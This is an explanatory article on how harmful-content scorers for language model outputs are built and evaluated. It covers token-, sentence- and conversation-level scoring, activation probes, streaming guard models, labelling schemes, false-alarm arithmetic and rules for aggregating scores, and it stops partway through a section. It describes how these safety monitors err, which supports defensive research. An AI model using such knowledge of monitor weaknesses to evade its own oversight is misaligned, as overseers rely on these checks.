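# Choosing the unit of evaluation for language model outputs: tokens, sentences, paragraphs, reasoning steps, turns and whole conversations

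## What is scored, what the scorer sees and what is decided

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to other text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Companies and researchers score what these models write. A company may want to stop a harmful answer before the user reads it. A researcher may want to know which of two models writes better summaries, or to reward a model in training for each sound step of a proof. Every score describes some stretch of text, from part of a word to a conversation of fifty messages. Whoever designs the evaluation has to choose that stretch, and the choice matters because the same text can look dangerous at one level and harmless at another.

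Suppose a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products should never be mixed. The model first writes two lines of reasoning for itself. One lists the pairs that make poisonous gas (bleach with ammonia, bleach with acids), and the other is a note to open with the warning. It then answers in two short paragraphs: "Never mix bleach with ammonia. Together they release toxic chloramine gas." and "Keep bleach away from vinegar too, since the pair gives off chlorine. If you notice a sharp smell, leave the room and get fresh air." The chatbot's operator has a scorer that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to help someone hurt people, and wants to block answers that score above 0.5. This answer should obviously be allowed, but whether it is depends on how the operator set up the scorer.

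### Unit, context, verdict and label

The *scored unit* is the stretch of text that receives one score. The *context* is all the text the scorer may read while producing that score, and it can be much larger than the unit. The *verdict* is the decision based on the scores, here whether to block or release the answer. For the cleaning answer, the unit could be a sentence, the context the whole conversation, and the verdict a single decision about the whole answer. People would call this "sentence-level evaluation", but they would use the same name for a system that shows the scorer only the sentence being scored, and the two systems will often disagree.

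Decades ago, social scientists distinguished the text being labeled from the context used to label it. In content analysis, the systematic sorting of texts into categories, the *recording unit* is the portion of text that gets a category label, according to *Content Analysis*, a 1996 manual by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. When GAO evaluators looked for signs of censorship in the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, their recording unit was the whole news story. The *context unit* is the larger stretch of text around the recording unit, and it contains what a coder needs to classify that unit, according to *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* (2016).

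Stemler's *An Overview of Content Analysis* (2001) applies the same scheme, taken from Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, to school mission statements. In one sentence, a school promised to improve social skills, develop responsible citizens and foster emotional growth. Stemler counted each of these three ideas as a recording unit and the whole sentence as their context unit. He concedes that choosing the sentence was arbitrary and that paragraphs or entire statements would have worked just as well.

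Some advice to human coders does not separate what is scored from what the scorer sees. *Practical Strategies for Health Equity Researchers to Enhance Analytic Rigor* (2022) tells coders that a unit must make sense on its own, which a few words or a single sentence often will not. That is sensible for researchers who later read the coded passages outside the transcript. A scorer that can still see the transcript can work with much smaller units.

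There is a fourth choice, and it causes more trouble than its low profile suggests: the level at which labels exist. A *label* is the judgement that counts as correct when someone trains or tests a scorer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained small classifiers to spot requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts that users send to a Google model. Each training prompt $S_i$ had one label, attack or no attack. Inside the language model, though, every one of the prompt's $n_i$ tokens (the pieces, often parts of words, in which the model reads and writes) has its own list of numbers, $x_{i,j}$. The simplest of the classifiers multiplies each list by a set of learned weights $w$ and takes the average:

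$$f(S_i) = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} w^\top x_{i,j}$$

The classifier then adds a constant to get a raw score, or *logit*, where a score above zero means "more likely than not". It converts the logit to a value between 0 and 1 and flags the prompt if that value exceeds a threshold.

So the label and the verdict both apply to the whole prompt, while the calculation uses individual tokens. No person judged any token, and training only pushed the average in the right direction, so colouring each token by its term $w^\top x_{i,j}$ would not reliably show where the harm is, even though the result would look like a map of it. An operator who wants to stop an answer partway through needs scores for unfinished text but typically has labels only for finished text. The easy fix is to copy the answer's label onto each of its tokens, but this labels every "the" in a phishing email as harmful.

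Content analysts often face the reverse mismatch, with labels on small pieces of text and a question about something large. Riley and Stoll, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Content Analysis*, say the general practice is to code each small unit and then recombine the codes. In one of their examples, two sociologists classified 46 works of American inspirational literature paragraph by paragraph to trace changes in popular religion over 80 years. Combining scores for small units into a score for a larger one, or *aggregation*, requires a rule. When only the larger unit has a score, locating a problem within it requires a guess, which nobody can check without labels on the smaller units.

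### Where one unit stops and the next begins

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary built from frequent character sequences. A common word like "bleach" may well be one token, while "chloramine" probably breaks into several. Because the cuts are based on frequency, they need not match units of meaning. Different tokenizers also cut the same answer in different places, so scores from models that use them can't be matched token by token.

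Sentence-splitting software relies mostly on full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. It makes mistakes on abbreviations, decimal numbers, code and the verbless fragments in bulleted lists. GAO calls sentence boundaries well defined, which is fair for newspaper prose but less so for a chatbot answer made mostly of bullets. Paragraphs end at blank lines, so ten bullets may count as one paragraph or as ten, depending on whether the model left blank lines between them.

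A *reasoning step* is a single inference, calculation or decision about what to try next in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. No punctuation mark ends a step, so evaluators split the text at line breaks, prompt the model to number its steps, or ask a second model to split the text. Steps probably have the least consistent boundaries of all the units, because one model may put three inferences on one line while another spreads one inference over five lines.

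A *turn* is everything one party writes before the other party speaks. Chat software marks each change of speaker, so turns in ordinary conversation are easy to separate. The boundaries are less clear when a model works as an agent, running searches and programs for an hour between two messages from the user. All of that could be one turn, or each search result could count as another speaker's turn.

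The largest unit is the *cumulative context*, which is the conversation from its start up to a given point (in general terms, a *prefix*), scored as a whole. Unlike sentences, these units overlap, so the user's opening message counts toward the score after turn one, turn two and turn forty. Every scorer has a limit on how much text it can process, and when a conversation exceeds that limit, somebody has to make an arbitrary choice about what to drop.

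Some evaluators use blocks of fixed length instead of natural boundaries. In *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, Krippendorff (2014) warns that book pages and 30-second slices of talk radio are easy to count and look objective, but a slice can separate a question from its answer and leave two pieces that nobody can interpret. Blocks of 200 tokens can cause the same problem.

Annotators can also mark the relevant passages wherever they find them, but then they can disagree about where a passage lies as well as what it is. A measure from 1950 compared only how many units two observers found, so annotators who each marked three passages in different places would have appeared to agree perfectly. Krippendorff's coefficient accounts for both overlap and category, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In his worked example, two observers mark nine units between them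 and reach 0.488, which he says no standard would accept. Ignoring the categories raises the figure only to 0.515, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from where the observers placed their units. *Segmenting the Data* recommends dividing the text first and coding it in a separate, independent step, which at least keeps an annotator's opinion of a passage from influencing where its boundaries go.

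### Annotators, judges and probes

A *human annotator* reads the text and applies a written set of categories. Human judgement is the standard for testing the other scorers, but it is slow and expensive, and it varies from person to person. The rate at which two annotators agree overstates their reliability, because they would agree fairly often by guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the chance agreement. In GAO's example, two coders agree on 6 of 10 units and the agreement expected by chance is 0.56, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.09.

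The size of the unit affects how well annotators agree, and the older literature mostly favours small units. Riley and Stoll say coding decisions are easier for a small unit than for an entire communication. GAO warns that a paragraph can hold too many ideas for one category and calls whole-text coding "almost always unreliable". However, Stemler notes that kappa, a measure of agreement, assumes independent units. Sentences from the same answer are not independent, so a kappa computed over thousands of sentences from a few dozen answers rests on less evidence than the sentence count suggests.

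An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score another model's text. GAO wrote in 1996 that computer programs could count words but could not classify sentences. An LLM judge will classify any text in its prompt, with as much context as fits. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, compared judges with other automatic metrics on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The judges agreed best with human ratings, but they were easy to game and gave higher scores to text that had changed in style or length without gaining any information. The label problem also applies here, because the human ratings covered whole responses, while some of the metrics worked on tokens and others on single statements. Good agreement with the ratings therefore cannot show that a token-based metric was right about any particular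 token.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers in the formula above, instead of its text. The model already computes those numbers, so running a probe takes very little extra computation. Kramár and colleagues report probes about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as judges, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, they tested user prompts, not model outputs, and probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones unless the design changed. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, fewer than one in ten prompts, to a judge. This combination missed fewer attacks than the judge alone.

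The three also differ in how much of the answer they can use. An annotator or a judge can read the whole answer before scoring its first sentence. In most language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a probe's score for a token doesn't reflect the text after it. A *streaming scorer*, which has to score text while the model is still writing, has the same restriction whatever its type.

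### Measuring how often a scorer is right

Two rates describe how well a scorer flags unacceptable items. The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable items that it flags, and the *true-positive rate* is the share of unacceptable items that it flags. (Some papers report the false-negative rate, which is one minus the true-positive rate.) A scorer that flags 20 of 1,000 harmless answers and 85 of 100 harmful ones has a false-positive rate of 2% and a true-positive rate of 85%. When harm is rare, most of its flags can still be wrong. If 100 answers in a million are harmful, the same scorer catches 85 of them and raises about 20,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues gave false positives the most weight when choosing their thresholds, in a field where attack requests closely resemble ordinary security work.

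Both rates are measured per unit, and papers do not always specify which unit. Suppose a scorer has a false-positive rate of 1% per sentence, and an operator blocks any answer containing a flagged sentence. If the errors are independent, a harmless answer of 20 sentences has a $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, chance of being blocked. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would usually be lower, but it can still be many times the per-sentence rate of 1%.

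Both rates also depend on the threshold, but *AUROC* does not. It is the chance that the scorer ranks a random bad item above a random good one. If three harmful answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the scorer ranks eight of the nine possible pairs correctly, so AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing scorers before anyone has picked a threshold. But it averages over all thresholds, including ones that flag too many harmless answers for any operator to use, so two scorers with equal AUROC can catch very different shares of harmful answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

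### The cleaning answer at each level

The scores in this table are invented for illustration. Each one rates how likely the text is to help someone hurt people.

| Scored unit | Text | What the scorer may read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | "Never" | everything up to that word | 0.05 |
| Token | "gas" | everything up to that word | 0.80 |
| Sentence | "Together they release toxic chloramine gas." | that sentence only | 0.70 |
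| Sentence | the same sentence | the whole exchange | 0.05 |
| Paragraph | the first paragraph of the answer | that paragraph only | 0.15 |
| Reasoning step | the list of pairs that make poisonous gas | that step only | 0.60 |
| Whole answer | both paragraphs | the answer only | 0.04 |
| Turn | the user's question | the question only | 0.10 |
| Conversation so far | question and answer | the whole exchange | 0.02 |

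The two rows for the sentence about chloramine have the same unit and wording and differ only in context. Alone, the sentence could come from a set of instructions, but after "Never mix" it gives the reason for a warning. The reasoning step is also ambiguous on its own, because a list of poisonous pairs doesn't show what the list is for.

The scorer can read "Never" when it scores "gas", so missing context cannot explain the 0.80. Scores for single tokens are noisy, and a simple probe may respond more to the topic than to what the text says about it. The right score for "gas" is also unclear, because people can judge whether an answer helps a poisoner, but few would know how to judge that for one word.

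The same scores can lead to different decisions, depending on how the operator combines them. Suppose the four sentences of the answer, each read alone, score 0.10, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.05. An operator who goes by the highest score blocks the answer, while one who goes by the mean, 0.29, releases it. An annotator who read the whole answer would label it acceptable, so blocking it is a false positive at the answer level. It is harder to say whether the 0.70 was itself a mistake, since an annotator who saw only that sentence might have given it a similar score.

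## Why scores for single tokens are noisy

In the cleaning example, the word "gas" scored 0.80 inside a warning against making the gas. Real scorers also produce such spikes. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and their paper, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, describes single-token scores as often noisy. A score may jump at one technical term and fall back at the next word, although the text has become no more dangerous.

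Scores for single tokens are noisy for four separate reasons. Many tokens have no correct score. Training often labels harmless tokens as harmful because they appear in a harmful text. A streaming scorer has to score each token before the rest of the sentence has been generated. And because an answer can run to thousands of tokens, a tiny error rate per token can become a large one per answer.

### Many tokens have no correct label

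Meaning depends on how words combine. "Mix", "bleach" and "ammonia" are all ordinary words on household bottles. An annotator who had to decide whether "ammonia" is a harmful token would judge the sentence around it and record that judgement next to the word, so the token's label would describe the sentence.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* when they measured how quickly a streaming scorer, Qwen3Guard-Stream, detected the first unsafe token. Citing low agreement between annotators on token labels, they asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence instead. They still had to drop the samples on which the annotators disagreed.

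Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, produced token labels anyway, for a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses called FineHarm. They tried three methods. One compared two versions of the same language model, with and without safety training, and marked the tokens to which the two gave very different probabilities. Another asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to make a harmful response harmless by deleting words, and marked whatever it deleted. Li and colleagues checked the results by hand and rejected both. The method they kept has three steps:

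1. A language model splits each response into sentences and labels each sentence harmful or harmless.
2. Responses stay in the dataset only if the sentence labels fit the label of the whole response. A harmful response needs at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless one must have none.
3. In each harmful sentence, a program marks the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful. Every other word counts as harmless.

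This procedure marks 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words in harmful responses to harmful prompts. If the model wrongly labeled "Together they release toxic chloramine gas" as harmful, the program would mark "release", "toxic", "chloramine" and "gas".

The methods can label the same words very differently. One example in the deletion prompt is "Igniting fires in vehicles, such as cars, trucks, or boats", and the model answer deletes only "Igniting fires". The part-of-speech rule would also mark "vehicles", "cars", "trucks" and "boats". It is hard to say which labelling is right, because the sentence is harmful as a whole and it is unclear whether "boats" contributes to the harm.

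Li and colleagues compared the methods by training the same scorer on each set of labels and measuring its F1, which is high only when a scorer catches most bad items and raises few false alarms. Averaged over harmful and harmless responses, F1 was 89.9 with the probability method, 92.8 with deletion and 97.9 with the part-of-speech rule. But they calculated F1 on whole responses, and a scorer trained on labels that are wrong about many single words can still classify whole responses correctly. Li and colleagues also found that their scorer stopped mostly at verbs and nouns, which they took as a sign that it attends to harmful actions and their objects. Since only content words could be labeled harmful under their rule, the scorer would probably have learned to do this anyway.

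A team at Ant Group later reviewed FineHarm by hand. Its *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes "substantial noise" in the token labels and argues that harm depends too much on context for an isolated token to have a stable label. The team gives no error rate and was introducing a rival benchmark, so the size of the problem is unclear. The criticism is plausible, though, because the labeling rule marks every noun in a harmful sentence as harmful. If "boats" is labeled harmful in one text and harmless in the next, a scorer trained on these labels will tend to give it an intermediate score, or to give a high score to any word that usually appears in harmful sentences.

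### Harmless openings take the label of a bad ending

Most training sets have no token labels. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built probes at Anthropic to stop its model Claude from helping with weapons of mass destruction. Each of their labels covers a whole exchange between user and model, but the probe has to score every token. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, reject the shortcut of copying an exchange's label onto all its tokens because, as with the phishing email, it marks harmless words such as "The" as unsafe.

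Cunningham and colleagues use a pair of texts to explain how the shortcut affects scores. Suppose exchanges A and B begin with the same question and the same harmless opening. A then turns harmful, so its label is 1, while B stays harmless and has the label 0. At any token of the shared opening, the language model has processed the same text in both exchanges, so its activations are identical and the probe has to give both the same score, $q$.

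Standard training uses a penalty called binary cross-entropy. It charges $-\log q$ when the label is 1 and $-\log(1-q)$ when the label is 0. For the two exchanges together, the penalty at that token is

$$L(q) = -\log q - \log(1-q)$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = -\frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{1-q}$$

The slope is zero when $q = 1-q$, so the penalty is lowest at $q = 0.5$, where it is 1.39 with natural logarithms. If a probe gave the harmless opening a sensible score of 0.05, the penalty would be 3.05, more than twice as much, and training would push the score back up towards 0.5.

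More generally, if a share $\pi$ of the training texts with a given opening end badly, the penalty is lowest at $q = \pi$. Training therefore moves the opening's score towards $\pi$, which is usually very different from the share in real use. About 44% of the responses in FineHarm are harmful. If Li and colleagues had copied response labels onto tokens, the score for an opening equally common in harmful and harmless responses would have moved towards 0.44, even if only one in ten thousand responses with that opening turned out harmful in real use.

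Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* measures this damage by comparing the same probe trained on the same data with different penalties. On SingStreamBench, Ant Group's own benchmark, which marks where harm begins, the probe's token-level AUROC rose from 0.918 with every token weighted equally to 0.953 with the penalty that Cunningham and colleagues designed to spare harmless openings. On FineHarm the gain was much smaller, from 0.947 to 0.956. So a probe can learn a good deal from copied labels, but it does worse at telling the harmful part of an answer from the rest, which is the purpose of a token score.

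Another remedy is to find where the harm starts and label the tokens accordingly. Zhao and colleagues did this for Qwen3Guard-Stream without human annotators. They cut each unsafe response after every token and had several language models continue it many times from each cut. If a classifier labeled at least 85% of the completed texts from a given point unsafe or controversial, that point became a candidate for the start of the harm.

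This step alone flags too early, because some models, when asked a harmful question, will write something harmful after almost any opening. Zhao and colleagues therefore showed each candidate prefix to a large LLM judge and told it to assess only the words already there. They set the boundary at the first token that failed both checks, labelled the tokens before it safe, and gave that token and all later ones the label of the whole response.

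This scheme still copies the unsafe label to every token after the boundary. One example answer from Zhao and colleagues turns unsafe in its second sentence and ends with ordinary advice about ventilation. Their rule would label every token of that advice unsafe. This hardly matters for a system that stops at the first flag, because nobody reads the advice, but it would matter a lot to someone using the scores to highlight dangerous passages.

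Kavumba and colleagues also have models continue the text from many points, but they don't check the existing words. They train their scorer, StreamGuard, to predict the average harmfulness of 16 continuations, four from each of four models. A scorer trained on boundaries may give the fragment "To build a bomb, first you must" a low score because it contains no instructions yet, but StreamGuard should score it high because instructions are likely to follow.

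A score for an opening can measure either whether the text is already harmful or how likely it is to become harmful. Evaluators need to pick one definition before they call a high score on a harmless opening a mistake. The right score for the opening shared by A and B is close to 0 under the first definition but could be 0.5 under the second. Copying the final label onto an opening gives a crude estimate of how likely the text is to become harmful, because it uses a single continuation from a training set with far too many harmful endings.

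Forecasts also depend on which model writes the rest of the text. StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of unsafe answers in time when it was trained on continuations from a single Llama model, but 85.9% when the continuations came from a Qwen model of similar size. Changing the model changed the scores StreamGuard was trained to predict, even though the text before each cut stayed the same.

### The scorer has to judge unfinished text

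A streaming scorer rates each token before the sentence is finished, so its scores would be noisy even with better labels. For example, "Mixing bleach with ammonia" may continue with "is a common accident in small bathrooms" or open a set of instructions. At the word "ammonia", the scorer can only estimate which is coming.

Li and colleagues trained several detectors on complete responses, then tested them on unfinished ones. They ran each detector after every new token, on the text up to that point, and counted a response as harmful once enough tokens had scored above a threshold. For a detector with 7 billion parameters, average F1 fell from 92.8 on complete text to 78.6 on growing text. Nearly all the new errors were false alarms. The detector wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses on complete text and 36.8% on growing text, even though ten tokens had to score above 0.9 before a response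 counted as harmful. Because it flagged more responses overall, it also caught more of the harmful ones, 98.4% compared with 92.3%.

Not seeing the rest of the response explains only part of the drop. The detector had also not been trained on unfinished text, and it had hundreds of chances to make a mistake instead of one. Li and colleagues' scorer, which was trained on both token labels and whole-response labels, reached 97.5 on growing text at the same size, higher than the first detector scored on complete responses.

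Zhao and colleagues give a fairer estimate of how much performance drops when a classifier can't see the full text. They built a streaming and a full-text version of Qwen3Guard from the same family of models. The streaming version scored about two points of F1 lower on average, which they attribute to its partial view of the text and its simpler design. This loss is modest, but it is an average over benchmarks and should be larger for answers whose meaning depends on their later parts.

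When a scorer reads the full text, a reassuring second half can also outweigh an alarming first half. This can't happen with a streaming scorer that stops the answer at the first flag, because the model doesn't generate the second half.

### Flags that come before the harm

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, tested whether scorers trained on token labels trigger a stop at the right point in a response. They used 300 responses from public benchmarks, chosen because the unsafe passages were easy to locate. Annotators marked the tokens with explicitly risky content, and the first marked token counted as the start of the harm. Fang and colleagues then recorded where each scorer first triggered a stop, as a fraction of the response's length.

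Qwen3Guard-Stream and the scorer from Li and colleagues, both trained on token labels, stopped responses too early. Far more of their stops than of the human marks fell near the beginning of the response. Fang and colleagues' own scorer, which uses no token labels and instead tracks features inside a classifier trained on whole texts, followed the human marks closely. They conclude that training on token labels makes scorers react to keywords.

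That may well be right, but the study gives it only weak support. Fang and colleagues plot the distributions of stopping points but give no figure for the gap, so a reader can't tell whether the typical stop came five tokens early or fifty. The scorer that performed best was also their own. Some early stops are also intended, because Li and colleagues trained their scorer to take likely future text into account. Qwen3Guard-Stream's early stops can't be explained this way, because its training labels mark everything before the boundary as safe.

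Zhao and colleagues' own timing test of Qwen3Guard-Stream can show that a scorer flags too late, but it can barely show that one flags too early. In the test's 813 unsafe responses, the model's first flag fell inside the sentence that annotators had marked in almost 86% of cases. But Kavumba and colleagues, who reused the test, mention in a footnote that the marked sentence is the first sentence of the response in 91% of the examples. A scorer that flagged every response within its first sentence, regardless of content, would therefore have scored 91%.

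Kavumba and colleagues go further and count any flag raised by the end of the marked sentence as on time, however early it comes. This rule favors models that predict harm before it appears, such as StreamGuard, which scores 92.6% against 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size. But a scorer that flagged everything immediately would score 100%, so timing scores mean little without a false-alarm rate. Kavumba and colleagues therefore also test on harmless answers that share much of their wording with unsafe ones, and StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of these.

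### Thousands of tokens, thousands of chances

The first section worked out how a 1% error rate per sentence could block 18% of harmless answers with 20 sentences. Tokens make the same arithmetic far worse. Suppose an operator blocks an answer as soon as one token crosses the threshold, and the scorer wrongly flags a harmless token with probability $p$. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

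$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.0001$, or one error in ten thousand tokens, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has a 9.5% chance of setting off an alarm. At 3,000 tokens the chance is 26%. Texts of that length are common in this work. For example, the exchanges about weapons in He and colleagues' tests average about 3,000 tokens.

Operators aim for a rate much lower than 26%. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their experiments so that a scorer would refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. To stay at 0.1% over 3,000 independent tokens, a scorer could wrongly flag only about one token in three million.

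Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, which affects how many texts set off a false alarm. If a paragraph about disease confuses the scorer at one word, it will probably confuse it at the next. For a text of 3,000 tokens with $p = 0.0001$, the false-alarm rate can be anything from 0.01%, when all the tokens go wrong together or not at all, to 30%, when no text contains more than one error. Suppose wrong flags come in runs of about 20 tokens. The scorer still flags 0.3 tokens per text on average, but that is only 0.015 runs per text, so about 1.5% of texts set off an alarm. A formula that assumes independent errors would overstate this rate by a factor of 17. An evaluator therefore has to measure the answer-level rate on whole answers, because it can't be calculated from the token-level rate alone.

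Correlated errors are fewer per text, but they are less random and fall mostly on some users. For example, a biologist may get false alarms every week from a system whose average performance looks excellent. According to He and colleagues, harmless discussions among biologists contain the same terms as dangerous requests, and earlier probes raised false alarms on them even though the training data included plenty of harmless scientific text. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did, although both had the same refusal rate on ordinary chats.

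A natural response to noise is to average the scores of several neighbouring tokens, a form of smoothing, so that one spike can't trigger an alarm by itself. Correlation limits how much this helps. Let each of $n$ scores have variance $s^2$, and let every pair have correlation $r$, so that the covariance of any two scores is $rs^2$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

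$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2} = \frac{s^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

If the scores are independent, $r = 0$ and the variance of their average is $s^2/n$. Averaging over 16 tokens, the window that both Cunningham and colleagues and He and colleagues use, would then cut the standard deviation to a quarter of a single score's. With $r = 0.5$, the variance is $8.5/16$, or 0.53, of a single score's, and the standard deviation falls only to 0.73. Averaging the 16 scores therefore reduces noise about as much as averaging two independent ones. A larger window hardly helps, because at this correlation the standard deviation never drops below 0.71 of a single score's.

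The 0.5 is an assumption, since neither paper reports how strongly its token scores correlate. The formula also assumes that distant tokens correlate as strongly as neighbours. In real text the correlation should fade with distance, so long windows will do somewhat better than the formula predicts. An experiment by Kavumba and colleagues provides slight evidence that neighbouring tokens are largely redundant. They trained one version of StreamGuard with labels on each of the first 64 tokens and every fourth token after that, and another with labels on roughly every eighth token. The F1 scores on model outputs were 82.0 and 81.9, respectively.

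Reducing the standard deviation to 0.73 of its original value still helps, because false alarms come from the extremes of the distribution. If the scores of harmless tokens followed a normal curve, a threshold that one token in ten thousand crosses would lie 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. After averaging, the same threshold would lie 5.1 standard deviations above it, and fewer than one window in five million would cross it. Real scores would probably improve less, because a whole paragraph of harmless virology can score high, and averaging within the paragraph won't correct that.

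### The case for scoring tokens anyway

Despite these problems, people score single tokens mainly to save time. An operator whose scorer needs the complete answer can either make the user wait for the check or show the answer and withdraw it later, when the user may have read it. Li and colleagues' scorer stopped harmful responses after the first 18% of the response on average, and it caught more than 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens. Benchmarks somewhat overstate how well such scorers work. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start, so a scorer has little harmless text to process first.

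A full-text scorer could also check an answer repeatedly as it grows, but it would have to reread the earlier text each time. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by sending the accumulated text to their full-text classifier after every 32 tokens. For an answer of 1,024 tokens, that means 32 checks and, unless the system stores its earlier work, almost 17,000 tokens of reading. A streaming scorer reads each token once, and in their measurements its running time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. The full-text classifier became increasingly slow by comparison as answers got longer.

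Probes need even less computation because they reuse what the language model has already computed, so an operator can score every token of every answer. Cunningham and colleagues compare probes with separate classifiers using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Ant Group's team found that its probe added less than 0.5% to the running time of a working system.

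Despite the noise, token scores still help show where the harm is. Ant Group's best probe had a token-level AUROC of 0.948, averaged over three test sets. That is good enough to direct a human reviewer to the right part of a long answer, but not to trust the score of any particular word, especially when the labels used to calculate the AUROC are unreliable.

Knowing where an answer goes wrong can also help in training, because a single score for a long answer doesn't identify the part that was wrong. Li and colleagues trained a model to avoid bad answers, once in the usual way and once with their token scores as weights, so that the most harmful tokens counted most. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated how harmless the new answers were on a scale from 1 to 10. The token weights raised the rating from 2.6 to 7.2 on prompts about emotional harm but lowered it from 5.7 to 3.9 on prompts about physical harm.

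## How token scores are combined into a verdict

The rule for combining token scores can greatly affect the verdict. When Kramár and colleagues ran several probes on prompts of roughly 900,000 tokens, the probes missed from 0% to 99% of the attacks, depending largely on how each combined its scores.

A small example shows why. Suppose a probe scores a text of 4,000 tokens. It gives a logit of +4 to 40 consecutive tokens that contain harmful instructions and −4 to all the others, and the operator blocks any text that scores above zero. The mean is

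$$\frac{40\times 4 + 3960\times(-4)}{4000} = -3.92$$

so the text gets through. The maximum is +4, so the operator would have blocked it. But in a harmless text where one stray token scores +6 and the rest score −4, the maximum is +6 and the operator blocks that text too. With scores of +4 and −4, the mean rises above zero only when more than half of the tokens look harmful, while the maximum needs just one.

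### Rules between the mean and the maximum

Let $z_t$ be the logit at token $t$ in a text of $n$ tokens. The mean is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_t$ and the maximum is $\max_t z_t$. Most of the other rules average over nearby tokens first. A *sliding-window mean* averages the latest $M$ scores at every position:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

With a window of 16, the stray token at +6 shares its window with fifteen tokens at −4, so the window's mean is −3.4. The 40 harmful tokens fill whole windows, whose means reach +4. To get one score for the text, the operator takes the highest window mean, $\max_t \bar z_t$, called the *maximum of rolling means*. This rule relies on harmful tokens being close together. If the same 40 tokens were spread out with 100 tokens between them, no window would contain more than one, and the highest mean would be −3.5.

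An *exponential moving average* does nearly the same job with less memory. At each token it mixes the new score with the previous average:

$$e_t = \gamma z_t + (1-\gamma)\,e_{t-1}$$

A moving average requires the program to store one number instead of the last 16 scores, which is why Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe with a sliding window but switched to a moving average for live use. The stray token lifts the average from −4 to −3 when $\gamma = 0.1$, but to +1 when $\gamma = 0.5$, which sets off a false alarm. If the scores were independent, a moving average would reduce noise as much as a plain average of $2/\gamma - 1$ scores, which is 19 scores at $\gamma = 0.1$ but only 3 at $\gamma = 0.5$. He and colleagues tried four values from 0.1 to 0.7 and found that detection got steadily worse as $\gamma$ rose.

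Other rules average over the whole text but give some tokens more weight than others:

$$\sum_t w_t z_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{m_t}}{\sum_s e^{m_s}}$$

In *softmax weighting*, $m_t$ is the token's own score, so high-scoring tokens count most. In *attention weighting*, the probe learns a second set of weights to calculate $m_t$, so a token can have a large weight without a high score. Both rules behave much like a maximum on short texts and more like a mean on very long ones. In the 4,000-token example, softmax weighting gives +3.7, because the 40 harmful tokens have almost all the weight. If the same 40 tokens are in a text of a million tokens, the other 999,960 each have a tiny weight but together outweigh them, and the result is −3.1.

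He and colleagues average the $K$ highest windows instead of taking only the highest one. If $T_K$ is the set of positions where those windows end, the score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t\in T_K}\bar z_t$$

The table applies each rule to three invented texts of 4,000 tokens. Every token scores −4 unless stated otherwise. The last text is harmless but contains a ten-token chemical name, and each of those tokens scores +8.

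| Rule | 40 harmful tokens at +4 | One stray token at +6 | Harmless ten-token name at +8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.9 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Maximum | +4.0 | +6.0 | +8.0 |
| Highest 16-token window | +4.0 | −3.4 | +3.5 |
| Highest moving average, γ = 0.1 | +3.9 | −3.0 | +3.8 |
| Highest moving average, γ = 0.5 | +4.0 | +1.0 | +8.0 |
| Softmax weighting | +3.7 | +4.5 | +8.0 |
| Mean of the 8 highest windows | +4.0 | −3.4 | +3.4 |

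None of these rules gives a positive number in the first column of scores and negative numbers in the other two, as a good rule would. Window averages handle stray tokens well, but only the mean lets the chemical name pass, and it also passes the harmful text. To release the text with the name and still catch the harmful one, the operator has to train the probe to give the name a lower score in harmless surroundings.

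### A training loss that spares harmless openings

Cunningham and colleagues have one label per exchange, and copying it onto every token pushes the scores of harmless openings towards 0.5. Their solution is to give each window its own weight in the training penalty:

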